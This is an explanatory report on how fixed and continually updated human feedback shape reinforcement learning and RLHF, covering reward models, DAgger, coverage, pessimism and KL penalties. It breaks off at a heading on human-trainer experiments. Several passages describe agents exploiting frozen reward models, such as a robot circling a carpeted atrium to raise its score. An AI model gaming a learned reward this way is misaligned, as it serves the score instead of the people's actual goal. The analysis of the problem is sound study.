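# Fixed and Continually Updated Human Feedback in Reinforcement Learning

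## What fixed and updated feedback are, and how advice goes out of date

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it more reward. For many tasks nobody can write down the right reward, or the reward arrives so rarely that the agent learns almost nothing from it. People can then guide the agent by suggesting actions, praising or criticising what it did, picking the better of two attempts, or demonstrating the task. The best-known methods of this kind are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists ChatGPT, Claude and Llama among the language models whose developers have used RLHF.

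Fixed feedback is all collected before training starts, while continually updated feedback keeps arriving as the agent changes. Fixed feedback is cheaper and simpler to collect, but people give it while watching a particular agent in a particular setting. It can go out of date because training is meant to change the agent.

### A robot that learns a route

Suppose a delivery robot has to get from the loading dock of a large building to an office on the far side. Its state is its location, and its actions are the directions it can take from there. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action, and it assigns a probability to each action in every state. The reward is a number that scores each step. In this example, the robot loses one point for every ten metres it drives before it reaches the office.

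At the first junction it has three options. The storeroom door leads to a dead end, and a robot that goes in drives 300 metres in all before it finds the office. The service corridor takes 120 metres and the atrium 60. The value of an action, written $Q(s,a)$, is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on, so the three options have values of −30, −12 and −6. The value of the junction itself, $V(s)$, is the average of these numbers, weighted by how often the current policy picks each option. The difference between the two is the advantage:

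$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Early in training, the robot picks the storeroom half the time and the service corridor half the time. The junction is then worth −21, and the corridor has an advantage of +9. Some weeks later, the robot has stopped using the storeroom and splits its trips between the corridor and the atrium. The junction is now worth −9, and the corridor's advantage has fallen to −3. The corridor is the same length as before, but it has gone from a good choice to a poor one because the robot's other choices improved.

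The same terms apply to a language model, but with fewer steps. The prompt is the state, a whole response is the action, and the policy is the set of probabilities the model assigns to possible responses.

### How people guide an agent

Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, distinguish demonstrations, in which the teacher carries out the task, from advice, which the teacher can give without doing so. They call advice about the next action guidance and advice about a past action feedback. A supervisor who tells the robot to turn into the atrium gives action advice. One who presses a green or red button after the turn gives praise or criticism. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that she only has to recognise whether the result was good, so she doesn't need to know the best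 route.

*Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists four ways advice can enter the learning process, taken from Najar and Chetouani. Reward shaping turns the advice into extra reward, value shaping treats it as evidence of how good an action is, policy shaping builds it into the policy, and decision biasing uses it to influence only the current choice of action. The method affects how long bad advice lasts. Decision biasing stops having an effect when the supervisor stops giving advice, whereas a changed value estimate remains until enough experience overwrites it.

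Methods also differ in what they take a button press to mean. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare several. In TAMER, a method from 2009, the agent treats each press as an estimate of the action's value under the policy the trainer has in mind. It fits a function to all the presses so far and takes the action with the highest prediction. COACH, from 2017, reads the press as the action's advantage under the agent's current policy. A third method, Advise, keeps a tally $\Delta$ of "right" minus "wrong" labels for each action and converts it into a probability that the action is good:

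$$P_c(a) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

Here $C$ is the assumed chance that the trainer labels an action correctly. The agent multiplies the probability based on feedback by the one based on its own experience, then rescales the result. With $C = 0.8$, three net approvals of the service corridor give it a feedback probability of about 98%. The tally doesn't record when feedback was given, so if the supervisor changes her mind, she has to criticise the corridor three times just to bring that probability back to 50%.

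In behavioural cloning, the agent learns more directly from demonstrations, by copying the teacher's action in each recorded state. A small error can take the agent to a state the teacher never visited, where it is more likely to make another. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) gives the classic result that, with an error rate of $\epsilon$ on the teacher's states and $T$ decisions per run, the bound on the expected number of mistakes grows with $T^2\epsilon$. If the teacher instead labels the states that the agent itself reaches, the bound grows with $T\epsilon$. For 100 decisions and an error rate of 1%, those terms are 100 and 1.

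The fourth form of guidance is the comparison. The supervisor watches two short clips and says which she prefers, which is often easier than giving either a mark. The usual way to learn from such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which each behaviour $i$ has a hidden score $r_i$ and the chance that a person prefers $i$ to $j$ depends only on the gap:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

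A gap of 1 means that people choose the higher-scoring clip about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means they choose it about 95% of the time. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these percentages. Developers find the scores by training a neural network, called the reward model, to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. For each pair, they minimise $-\log P(c \succ d)$, where $c$ is the clip the person chose and $d$ is the one she rejected.

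That is the first step of standard RLHF. In the second, the reward model takes the place of the people. The policy produces new behaviour, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards what scored well. Because the reward model is only a stand-in, developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r_\theta\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

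The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting policy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The method is appealing because it needs little human feedback. In the 2017 robot and video-game experiments that introduced it to deep learning, people compared clips one to two seconds long, and Zhang and colleagues put the amount of feedback at as little as 1% of the agent's actions.

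### Four arrangements

The behaviour the policy learns from can be old or new, and so can the human judgements of that behaviour, whatever form the guidance takes.

| Arrangement | Behaviour the policy learns from | When people judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed feedback | Recorded before training | Before training only |
| Fresh samples with fixed labels | Produced by the current policy and scored by a reward model | Before training only |
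| Iterated feedback | Produced by the latest policy, round by round | Once per round |
| Continual feedback | Produced by the current policy | Throughout training |

Under fixed feedback, the robot's supervisor marks fifty recorded trips and then gives no more feedback. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method for language models, normally works this way. It adjusts the policy's probabilities on a stored set of comparisons, without a reward model. With fresh samples and fixed labels, the supervisor still marks only the original fifty trips, but a network trained on her marks scores every new trip. InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, followed this pattern. According to Lambert, OpenAI trained its reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, then had the language model write new responses to 31,000 prompts for the reward model to score.

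With iterated feedback, the supervisor returns every Friday to watch that week's trips. *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022) is an example despite its title, because its agents learned over five rounds of interaction with users. One agent started with about a quarter of the human demonstrations that the main version had, and the feedback still improved it. With continual feedback, the supervisor walks beside the robot with her two buttons. The 2017 comparison experiments also used continual feedback, since the reward model learned from new comparisons while the agent trained.

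Published papers seldom distinguish these arrangements. They use "online" for any of the last three, so a reader has to check each time whether a human was involved. For Zhang and colleagues, it means that a trainer must be available while the agent learns. Sun uses it for reinforcement learning on a reward model built from an offline dataset, with no trainer present. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), feedback is online if the reward model keeps learning in parallel with the agent. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, acknowledge that the terms "lack a unified definition". They count a frozen reward model as online "for the sake of simplicity", and mention other researchers who class the same set-up as offline. A claim that online training beats offline training may therefore be about new human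 judgements, or only about new samples.

### How sound guidance goes bad

Guidance is stale if it was sound when a person gave it but misleads the agent now. The four categories below are this report's own, not a standard classification in the field, and a real case can fit two of them at once.

The agent may learn behaviour that nobody has judged. Suppose the supervisor preferred the trip through the atrium in every recorded comparison, and the atrium is the only carpeted part of the building. A reward model can fit her choices perfectly by rewarding time spent on carpet. Its scores are right as long as the robot drives more or less as it did in the recordings. But when the robot is trained to maximize the score, it learns to circle the atrium and never deliver anything. The supervisor's choices weren't mistaken, but she never saw a robot do that. This problem is called distribution shift,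 a difference between the behaviour on which a model was trained and the behaviour to which it is applied. Here it leads to overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* cites experiments from 2017 and 2018 in which agents learned to exploit frozen reward models, and nobody could close the loopholes because no new feedback came in. Models that predict praise and criticism have the same weakness. *CueLearner* (2025) refines a finished policy with a learned model of a trainer's feedback, but the training data cover only the situations to which the original policy led. One remedy in the paper is to collect new feedback on the refined actions and retrain. Coverage theory studies how much behaviour the first judgements must cover before an agent can do without new ones.

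Feedback can also go out of date without the robot entering new territory, because the supervisor may have judged an action against what the robot used to do. When the robot still drove into the storeroom half the time, she was right to press the green button for the service corridor, which had an advantage of +9. If that press is replayed after the robot has found the atrium, it rewards an action whose advantage is now −3. TAMER assumes that trainers rate actions against a fixed ideal, so their feedback stays valid, while COACH assumes that they rate improvement, so their feedback goes out of date as the robot learns. Experiments with human trainers have found the pattern COACH assumes. Comparisons should hold up better in this respect. "Corridor over storeroom" remains true, though it is no longer informative because the robot has stopped choosing between those two.

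Advice also goes out of date when the learner finds a better option than any the adviser knows. Suppose a goods lift would cut the trip to 40 metres, but the supervisor has never heard of it. Her advice to take the atrium is the best the robot can follow for weeks, but it becomes bad advice once the robot discovers the lift. Evaluation is less limited by what the trainer knows, because a person can judge a skill she lacks, much as a coach can improve an athlete who outplays him. Zhang and colleagues report a study of an Atari bowling game in which agents trained on human evaluations ended up playing better than their trainers. But evaluation also stops helping when the trainer can no longer tell which of two good attempts is better.

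Finally, the world can change while the agent stays as it was. The building's managers close the atrium for repairs, or the staff decide that they are tired of robots crossing it at lunchtime. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, study this case with assistants that store a user's preferences in memory. Their example is a robot that has noted that its user likes Coke, after she has moved on to Sprite. An assistant that asks questions only when its memory holds no answer will not ask here, because the memory does hold an answer. Liang and colleagues prove that if a user's wishes switch at most $K$ times over $T$ tasks, such an assistant makes a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to $T$ unless it accepts corrections after acting. With corrections that reveal the right action it makes at most one mistake per switch, so at most $K$.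 (An assistant that asked before every task would catch the change as well, at the price of asking before every task.)

### Why an agent cannot easily tell what went wrong

Some advice is wrong from the start because the supervisor pressed the wrong button, misread the floor plan, or was not paying attention. Such advice is not stale, and it needs a different remedy. The agent should discount everything a careless supervisor says, but if her wishes have changed, it should drop her old statements and trust the new ones. Judgements made relative to an earlier policy need adjusting to the present one, and a reward model that has become inaccurate on unjudged behaviour needs more judgements.

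The robot may be unable to tell these cases apart during training. It has a stored label marking the service corridor as good, but its driving record suggests the atrium is better. The same conflict would appear if the label were a mistake, if it were left over from the storeroom days, or if it were sound and reflected something absent from the record, such as a rule against crossing the atrium during fire drills. If the robot has no reward except the human labels, it may not detect a conflict.

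Recording more context with the feedback would help. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) treat every piece of feedback as conditional on the state of the person (what she knew, how tired she was), the interface and the agent when the feedback was given. A dataset that holds only pairs of clips and a choice records none of these. Even a full record would not settle every case. In another example from Liang and colleagues, the assistant serves a sleepy user her usual Coke, and she tells it that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. Had she said only "tea, please", the assistant could not have known whether this was an exception or a change of mind.

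The simplest rule is to follow the most recent advice. In *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), a method for following spoken instructions, new advice overwrites any older advice that it contradicts. This works well when people change their minds, but it also lets one careless remark overwrite a good instruction, and it doesn't help an agent once people stop speaking to it.

### Why developers use fixed feedback all the same

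The first reason for using fixed feedback is cost. In principle, Sun writes, people could respond to every answer a language model gives during training, but in practice this is too expensive, so developers collect a dataset and work from that. According to Lambert, a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000. Lambert also describes delays that keep a team from getting judgements on its newest model immediately. The judgements arrive in weekly batches over a period such as six weeks, buyers expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches, and sought-after specialists in mathematics or coding must be booked weeks ahead.

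Giving a robot new feedback as it learns takes up somebody's attention. *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (2022) lists as a limitation of its method that a coach must be present throughout training. The researchers then let coaches comment on recorded attempts instead, which worked at least as well as live advice in two simulated environments. A project can therefore avoid some of the demand on people's attention by not requiring immediate reactions, while still collecting new feedback.

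Fixed feedback is also much simpler to work with. Training with DPO on stored comparisons requires neither a reward model nor a system for generating new responses. Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with such methods, though he judges their results slightly worse than those of reinforcement learning. A small team can download an open dataset and try a dozen variations in the time it would take to arrange a new round of human judgements.

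Fixed feedback also makes experiments easier to reproduce. If two laboratories train on the same file of judgements, they can attribute a difference in results to their methods. Nobody can repeat a session with a live trainer, because the trainer reacts to a particular agent at a particular time. This difference may affect how often researchers publish their data. A table in the survey by Zhang and colleagues lists 30 studies, 12 of which needed a trainer during learning, and none of those 12 published its human data. Of the 18 that used recordings, 8 published theirs.

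Finally, recorded guidance can be safer to collect, because new feedback on the current policy requires that policy to act, and a half-trained car or drone can hurt someone. Zhang and colleagues describe a small drone that learned to follow a forest trail from the footage of cameras worn by a hiker, labelled with the directions the hiker walked, so no unskilled drone had to fly among the trees to produce the data. However, their survey also covers work in which a person watches the agent explore and blocks catastrophic actions before they happen, which recorded feedback cannot do.

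## Theory: what can be learned from feedback collected before training

Fixed feedback saves money only if an agent can learn the task from it. Theorists have studied this most closely for demonstrations and comparisons. They ask how much worse the trained policy can be than a good one after a given amount of feedback, and whether new human feedback would reduce the difference.

### How copying errors add up

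In behavioural cloning, one error can lead to more. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the classic bound in terms of cost. Suppose the learner's action differs from the expert's in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states the expert visits, and each of $T$ steps has a cost between 0 and 1. The learner's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\epsilon$. The bound grows with $T^2$ because the learner can make an error at any of the $T$ steps, and an error can raise the cost of that step and every later one.

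For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound of 100 points is the most the agent could possibly lose, so it rules nothing out. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen that has an exact answer. A program predicts a sequence one item at a time, and each prediction builds on the previous one. A wrong item makes the later ones wrong too, until a second error happens to cancel the first. The expected number of mistakes is

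$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

At an error rate of 1%, this comes to half a mistake in a sequence of 10 and about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100. A test that supplied the correct previous item every time would find only one mistake in 100.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to go back to the expert. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), first trains a policy on recorded demonstrations. It then runs that policy, has the expert say what she would have done in each state the policy reached, adds her answers to the dataset and trains a new policy on all the data collected so far. After several rounds, it returns the policy that did best in validation. If the delivery robot tends to drift towards the loading ramp, the supervisor soon has to say how to get away from the ramp, which her own trips never showed.

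DAgger collects feedback iteratively but keeps all its old labels. They stay valid as the robot improves because the supervisor's answer, such as "turn left here", depends only on the robot's state. But praise for doing better than usual goes out of date, because it is relative to how well the robot was performing at the time.

DAgger's extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can always recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows only in proportion to $T$. But if a wrong turn sends the robot down a flight of stairs, the expert can't undo it, and $u$ may be as large as $T$, in which case the bound is no better than the one for plain copying.

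The error rate $\epsilon_N$ also differs from the $\epsilon$ in the first bound. It is the error of the best single policy on all the states that the successive learners reached, and the right action may be harder to learn in those states than in the ones the expert reached. The number of rounds in the guarantee grows roughly with $uT$, so longer tasks require more answers from the expert. In experiments, the method beat earlier approaches at steering a kart in a racing game, where the expert was a person, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program.

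### When recorded demonstrations are enough

The contrast between $T^2\epsilon$ and $T\epsilon$ became a standard argument for questioning the expert during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the gap is often smaller than it looks. They consider a copy trained with the logarithmic loss, which charges the learner $-\log p$ when it gave probability $p$ to the action the expert took. Language models learn from text with the same loss. Instead of taking a per-step error rate as given, Foster and colleagues ask how the shortfall depends on the number $n$ of recorded runs. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, it is at most

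$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The number of steps doesn't appear. If every step can earn one point, then $R = T$ and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. With 1,000 candidate policies, 10,000 recorded runs and $\delta = 0.05$, it is about 0.85 points for runs of 100 steps and 1.7 points for runs of 200.

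The proof compares whole runs. Until their first disagreement, the copy and the expert pass through the same states, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is in control. The logarithmic loss keeps that chance to roughly $\log|\Pi|/n$. A run with a disagreement can lose at most $R$, and the bound counts all of it as lost, so what the copy does after the first disagreement doesn't matter.

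This is consistent with the older theorem, whose bound has to allow for errors spread across every run. A per-step error rate of 1% over 100 steps could mean one error in every run, and every run might then go badly. It could also mean that one run in 100 is wrong from start to finish and the other 99 are perfect, in which case the average loss is at most one point.

The result requires some candidate policy to match the expert exactly, which theorists call realizability. It also requires the policy to share parameters across steps, as a single neural network used throughout a task does. If the learner fits a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ itself grows with $T$, the quadratic penalty returns, and querying the expert helps again if the expert can recover from mistakes. Nearly all practical work shares parameters, so the second condition is easier to meet.

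The third condition is that the expert is consistent. If the supervisor takes the atrium on some days and the corridor on others for no visible reason, the number of recorded runs that the robot needs can grow with $T^2$, even if it shares parameters. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the candidate policies, no method of questioning the expert, including going back to her for more feedback, improves on their bounds in the worst case, whether or not she is consistent.

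Realizability is the hardest condition to check. Foster and colleagues ensured it in their experiments by training a neural network as the expert and giving the copy the same architecture. The copy's loss then stayed level as runs got longer, for a simulated walker and for the Atari game BeamRider. In a task where the network had to close brackets in the right order, the loss grew with length because the expert had to become more complex. A human expert has no known architecture, and she may steer by the sound of footsteps around a corner, which a robot without a microphone cannot hear. When no candidate matches the expert, the extra factor of $T$ returns under one measure of the mismatch but not under a stricter one.

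Questioning the expert can still help for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but a simple second action can repair a wrong first one. DAgger can ignore the complicated rule and learn the repair, while a learner with only recordings has to master the rule. In a related construction, the expert also states how much worse each alternative action would be. This extra information makes learning far faster when the expert gives it for states the learner reaches, but doesn't help at all when added to recordings of the expert's own runs. Foster and colleagues call such examples somewhat contrived and leave open how often real tasks resemble them.

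### Rare responses and coverage

Errors cannot build up in this way when a language model's whole response counts as one action. However, training on comparisons may lead the policy to responses that people judged rarely or never. Coverage describes how well the judged behaviour includes the behaviour the agent may come to produce. A simple measure is the ratio $\pi(a)/\mu(a)$, where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that a policy gives response $a$ and $\mu(a)$ is that response's share of the judged data. If a policy gives a response half the time and that response makes up 1% of the data, the ratio is 50. If nobody judged the response, the ratio is infinite. The largest ratio over all responses measures how poorly the data cover the policy.

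Suppose a prompt has a good response A with a true reward of 1, an ordinary response B with a reward of 0, and 100 rare responses with a reward of −1 each. People have compared A with B 200 times and preferred A 146 times, so the estimated reward of A is close to 1. They have compared each rare response with B only twice. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rare response beats B with probability $1/(1+e) \approx 0.269$ and wins both comparisons with probability $0.269^2 \approx 0.07$, so about seven of the 100 rare responses will win both.

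A higher score always makes an unbeaten response's two wins more likely, so no finite score fits best, and the reward model gives the response the highest score available, say 5. A policy that maximizes the estimated reward drops A in favour of one of the seven, and its true reward falls from 1 to −1. Ordinary variation in people's choices is enough to cause this, even if nobody makes a careless mistake, because maximizing the score selects responses that won by luck.

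Twenty new comparisons between the policy's new favourite and B expose the error. The favourite wins five or six of them on average, and the chance that it wins more than half is under 1%. If it wins five, its record becomes 7 wins and 15 losses, and its estimated reward drops from 5 to $\ln(7/15)$, or about −0.76. The policy may then move on to the next unbeaten response, but checking all seven this way takes about 140 comparisons, while giving every rare response 20 more comparisons before training would take 2,000. New judgements require fewer comparisons here because people check only the responses the policy comes to favour.

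The judgements do have to be new, because with fresh samples but fixed labels, the reward model would keep scoring the overrated response at 5 however often the policy produced it.

### Caution without new labels

A developer who can't collect more labels can still allow for how little evidence supports each reward estimate. Pessimism means optimizing a lower confidence bound on the reward, a value that the true reward probably exceeds, instead of the best estimate. A response with a true win rate of 22% would win two comparisons out of two about 5% of the time, so after two wins the 95% lower bound on the win rate is 22%, which corresponds to a reward of about −1.2. The lower bound for A, with its 200 comparisons, is about 0.75, so a pessimistic policy stays with A.

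Pessimism can also make the policy reject a good response. If one of the unbeaten responses really had a reward of 3, the policy would reject it on the same evidence, and only new labels could reveal the mistake.

The KL penalty is a cruder form of caution. The policy that best trades off estimated reward $r$ against distance from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has a simple form:

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

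Each response's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its estimated reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A smaller $\beta$ makes the factor grow faster. Suppose the starting policy gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.499 and one overrated response 0.001. Their estimated rewards are 1, 0 and 5, but the overrated response's true reward is still −1.

| Policy | A | B | Overrated response | Estimated reward | True reward |
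|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| $\beta = 1.5$ | 65% | 33% | 2% | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 68% | 25% | 7% | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 14% | 2% | 84% | 4.34 | −0.70 |

As the penalty weakens, the estimated reward keeps rising, while the true reward improves a little and then collapses, a pattern called overoptimization. The change is abrupt. The overrated response becomes as likely as A when $\beta$ falls to about 0.64, and it gets most of the probability soon after $\beta$ drops below that.

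A developer who knew the true rewards could choose $\beta$ to avoid this, but would then not need the estimates. The penalty depends only on how likely a response was at the start, so it holds back good rare responses as much as overrated ones. It also slows the move from B to A. Even if every reward were estimated correctly, the policy for $\beta = 1.5$ would give the inferior response B a third of the time. Pessimism is more selective because it penalizes only responses about which little is known.

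### Guarantees for fixed comparisons

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn pessimism into an algorithm with a guarantee. Their method, FREEHAND, first finds the reward function that best explains the recorded choices. It then keeps every reward function that explains them almost as well, and picks the policy that does best, relative to a reference policy, under the least favourable of these. If $n$ is the number of comparisons, the policy falls short of a chosen target policy by at most

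$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,C^2\kappa^2\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many distinct reward functions are under consideration, and $\delta$ is again the chance of failure. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons.

The coefficient $C$ measures coverage by comparing the error a reward function could make on the target policy's behaviour with its typical error on the recorded pairs. If the reference policy produced half of the recorded data, $C^2$ is at most the largest probability ratio defined earlier, so a ratio of 50 could require 50 times as many comparisons as a ratio of 1. The data need to cover only the target policy and can leave out any amount of bad behaviour, because the method avoids whatever they don't cover. With that reference policy, the guarantee also implies that the result is about as good as the recorded behaviour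 or better.

The factor $\kappa$ reflects how much a choice reveals about rewards. When one response is far better than another, people almost always choose it, so the choice no longer shows how large the gap is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, widening the range of possible rewards from 1 to 5 raises $\kappa^2$ from about 26 to about 22,600. The bound then requires nearly 900 times as many comparisons, although a real dataset may be easier than the worst case.

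FREEHAND needs no new human labels, but its guarantee depends on several assumptions. The true reward function must be among the candidates, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a reward model too simple to fit all behaviour. Rewards must be bounded, and people's choices must depend only on the difference in reward between the two options. The reward must also stay the same. Good coverage won't help if the supervisor changes her mind or judges the robot against its own past performance. The last step of the algorithm is also computationally hard in general, so Zhan and colleagues suggest an approximation for practical use.

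Comparing whole runs makes the coverage requirement much stricter. Suppose the target policy is twice as likely as the recorded one to take the right action at each of 20 steps. The ratio of their probabilities is 2 at each step, but for the whole run it can be $2^{20}$, or about a million. Zhan and colleagues prove that even with good coverage of the separate steps, there are problems in which the shortfall stays above a fixed level however many comparisons people have made. For example, the recordings may contain every good turn on the way to the office but no single trip that has them all, and a supervisor who compares whole trips doesn't say which turn decided her choice.

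If people compare two actions in the same state instead, coverage of states and actions can be enough. This version of the result assumes they judge each action by how well things would go if the best policy took over afterwards. Like TAMER, it assumes a fixed standard, and this assumption would not hold for trainers who reward improvement.

In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for language models, with the KL penalty included. They assume the Bradley-Terry model and a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the response. Their pessimistic method subtracts an uncertainty term from the estimated reward. This term is large when a response differs from the reference in ways that few recorded comparisons have tested. They argue that without pessimism, standard RLHF and DPO are guaranteed to reach the best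 policy only if the data cover the entire range of prompts and responses.

No dataset comes close to that. Xiong and colleagues point to RLHF training that moved a policy more than 25 units of KL divergence from its starting point. A typical response from the trained policy is then about $e^{25}$, or 70 billion, times more likely under that policy than under the starting one. People who judged only the starting policy's responses would almost certainly never have seen such a response.

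The confidence bounds in these proofs also can't be computed for neural networks, because nobody can calculate a network's uncertainty exactly. A common substitute is to train five reward models on the same comparisons and subtract a multiple of the variance among their scores from the average score. This penalizes a rare response when the five models score it differently, but not when all five overrate it, which may well happen if they all learned from the same two comparisons that it won by chance.

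### What new comparisons add

Xiong and colleagues also analyse training in which people judge new responses in batches. They classify training as offline if a reward model scores new samples without further human answers, so their online results are about new human labels. In one of these results, training starts with an existing dataset and adds comparisons between the latest policy's responses and those of a reference policy. The existing data must still cover the best policy reasonably well, but Xiong and colleagues expect the new comparisons to cover it better because they come from policies that are getting closer to it. Their analysis suits datasets whose old and new parts are similar in size, as with Llama 2, whose developers had 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected 1.4 million more.

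The people who provide the starting data may also differ in how well they judge. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) models each rater's competence when using old comparisons to give online learning a head start, and reports that this lowers losses during learning.

In another result, Xiong and colleagues need no existing data at all. Their algorithm keeps two policies. The first maximizes the estimated reward with the usual KL penalty. The second looks for responses whose reward relative to the first is most uncertain, but it may stray from the first policy only as far as the expected information justifies. People then compare a response from each. To come within $\alpha$ of the best policy, the method needs a number of new comparisons on the order of

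$$\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2\alpha^2}$$

where $\gamma$ shrinks as the range of possible rewards widens, for the same reason that $\kappa$ grows. Good coverage is no longer a condition, because the algorithm creates its own. The price is a large number of human answers. For ten features, a small reward range ($\gamma \approx 0.2$) and $\alpha = 0.1$, each batch would contain about 26,000 comparisons, and the number of batches grows slightly faster than the number of features. Formulas like this describe how the need for feedback grows and are of little use for planning a budget.

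New labels can still go to waste if people compare the wrong pairs. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove this for VPO, an earlier method that draws both responses in each comparison from its current policy and favours responses whose reward is uncertain relative to a baseline. Their example has three possible responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Suppose the baseline is the best response and the first comparison happens not to include it. VPO then favours the other two because it is still unclear how they compare with the baseline. Its policy concentrates on those two, and people compare them with each other round after round.

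The policy has at least a 16% chance of staying half a point or more below the optimum for up to $\frac{1}{2}e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward considered possible. For $r_{\max} = 1$, that is about 11,000 rounds when $\beta = 0.1$ and more than 240 million when $\beta = 0.05$.

Comparing each new response with one from the fixed starting policy doesn't reliably solve the problem. If that policy mostly gives poor responses, the new response wins nearly every time, and the comparisons provide little information about which of two good responses is better. Li and Yan instead compare the current policy with the previous one, so the standard rises as the policy improves. According to Xiong and colleagues, the developers of Claude did something similar by having people compare responses from models saved at different points in training.

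Under Li and Yan's scheme, the total shortfall over $n$ rounds grows in proportion to $n^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, ignoring logarithms and factors that don't depend on $n$. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero. When $\beta$ is small, the total grows at close to the square root of $n$. The scheme uses one new human comparison per round and avoids the exponential wait, but the proof covers only a single prompt. The bound also grows at least as fast as the square of the number of possible responses, which is manageable for three responses but not for all the texts a language model could write.

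### Why simple methods may still work

Most developers use standard RLHF, which doesn't deliberately search for uncertain responses. Theorists call it greedy because it optimizes the current reward estimate as it stands. Kang (2026) argues in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that its success is less surprising when judged only by whether the reward model ranks the right response first. The usual measure is harder to satisfy because it also requires the policy to give every other response the correct probability.

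Kang reports that, by the usual measure, the number of fixed comparisons needed to reduce the shortfall to $\alpha$ is proportional to $1/\alpha$ in a 2025 analysis by Wu and colleagues. Kang proves that a number proportional to $\log(1/\alpha)$ is enough if the measure counts only the top-ranked response. Reaching a shortfall of 0.001 then takes three times as many comparisons as reaching 0.1, instead of 100 times as many. These comparisons can all come from the starting policy, with no new labels during training. Kang also shows that if greedy training receives a new human answer in every round, the total shortfall never exceeds a fixed limit, however long training continues.

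The proof makes the familiar assumptions that the true reward function is among the candidates and that rewards are bounded. The more demanding assumption is that, under every candidate reward function, a single response beats all the others by at least some minimum margin. Kang defends this by arguing that users may not notice smaller differences. But a good answer to most prompts has many equally good paraphrases, so no single response is best. Choosing any of these paraphrases would do no harm, though the current proof doesn't cover that case.

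Kang sets no separate coverage condition, but coverage still affects the constants. The analysis relies on the KL penalty keeping each response's probability at or above $e^{-2B/\beta}$ times its starting value, where $B$ is the largest size a reward can have. Every response therefore keeps some chance of being generated and judged, but with $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is only about two in a billion. Li and Yan set out to remove this kind of exponential quantity, because a bounded total shortfall can still be enormous. Fixed data have a similar weakness. If the starting policy gives a certain response once in a thousand tries, 1,000 comparisons between its responses will include that response about twice, as often as people judged each rare response in the earlier example.

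## Experiments with human trainers: feedback follows the learner's behaviour

Most of the guarantees above assume that people judge behaviour against the same standard throughout training. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption for live praise and criticism. They checked whether people rate the same step differently after watching the learner do worse, equally well or better.

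### The virtual dog

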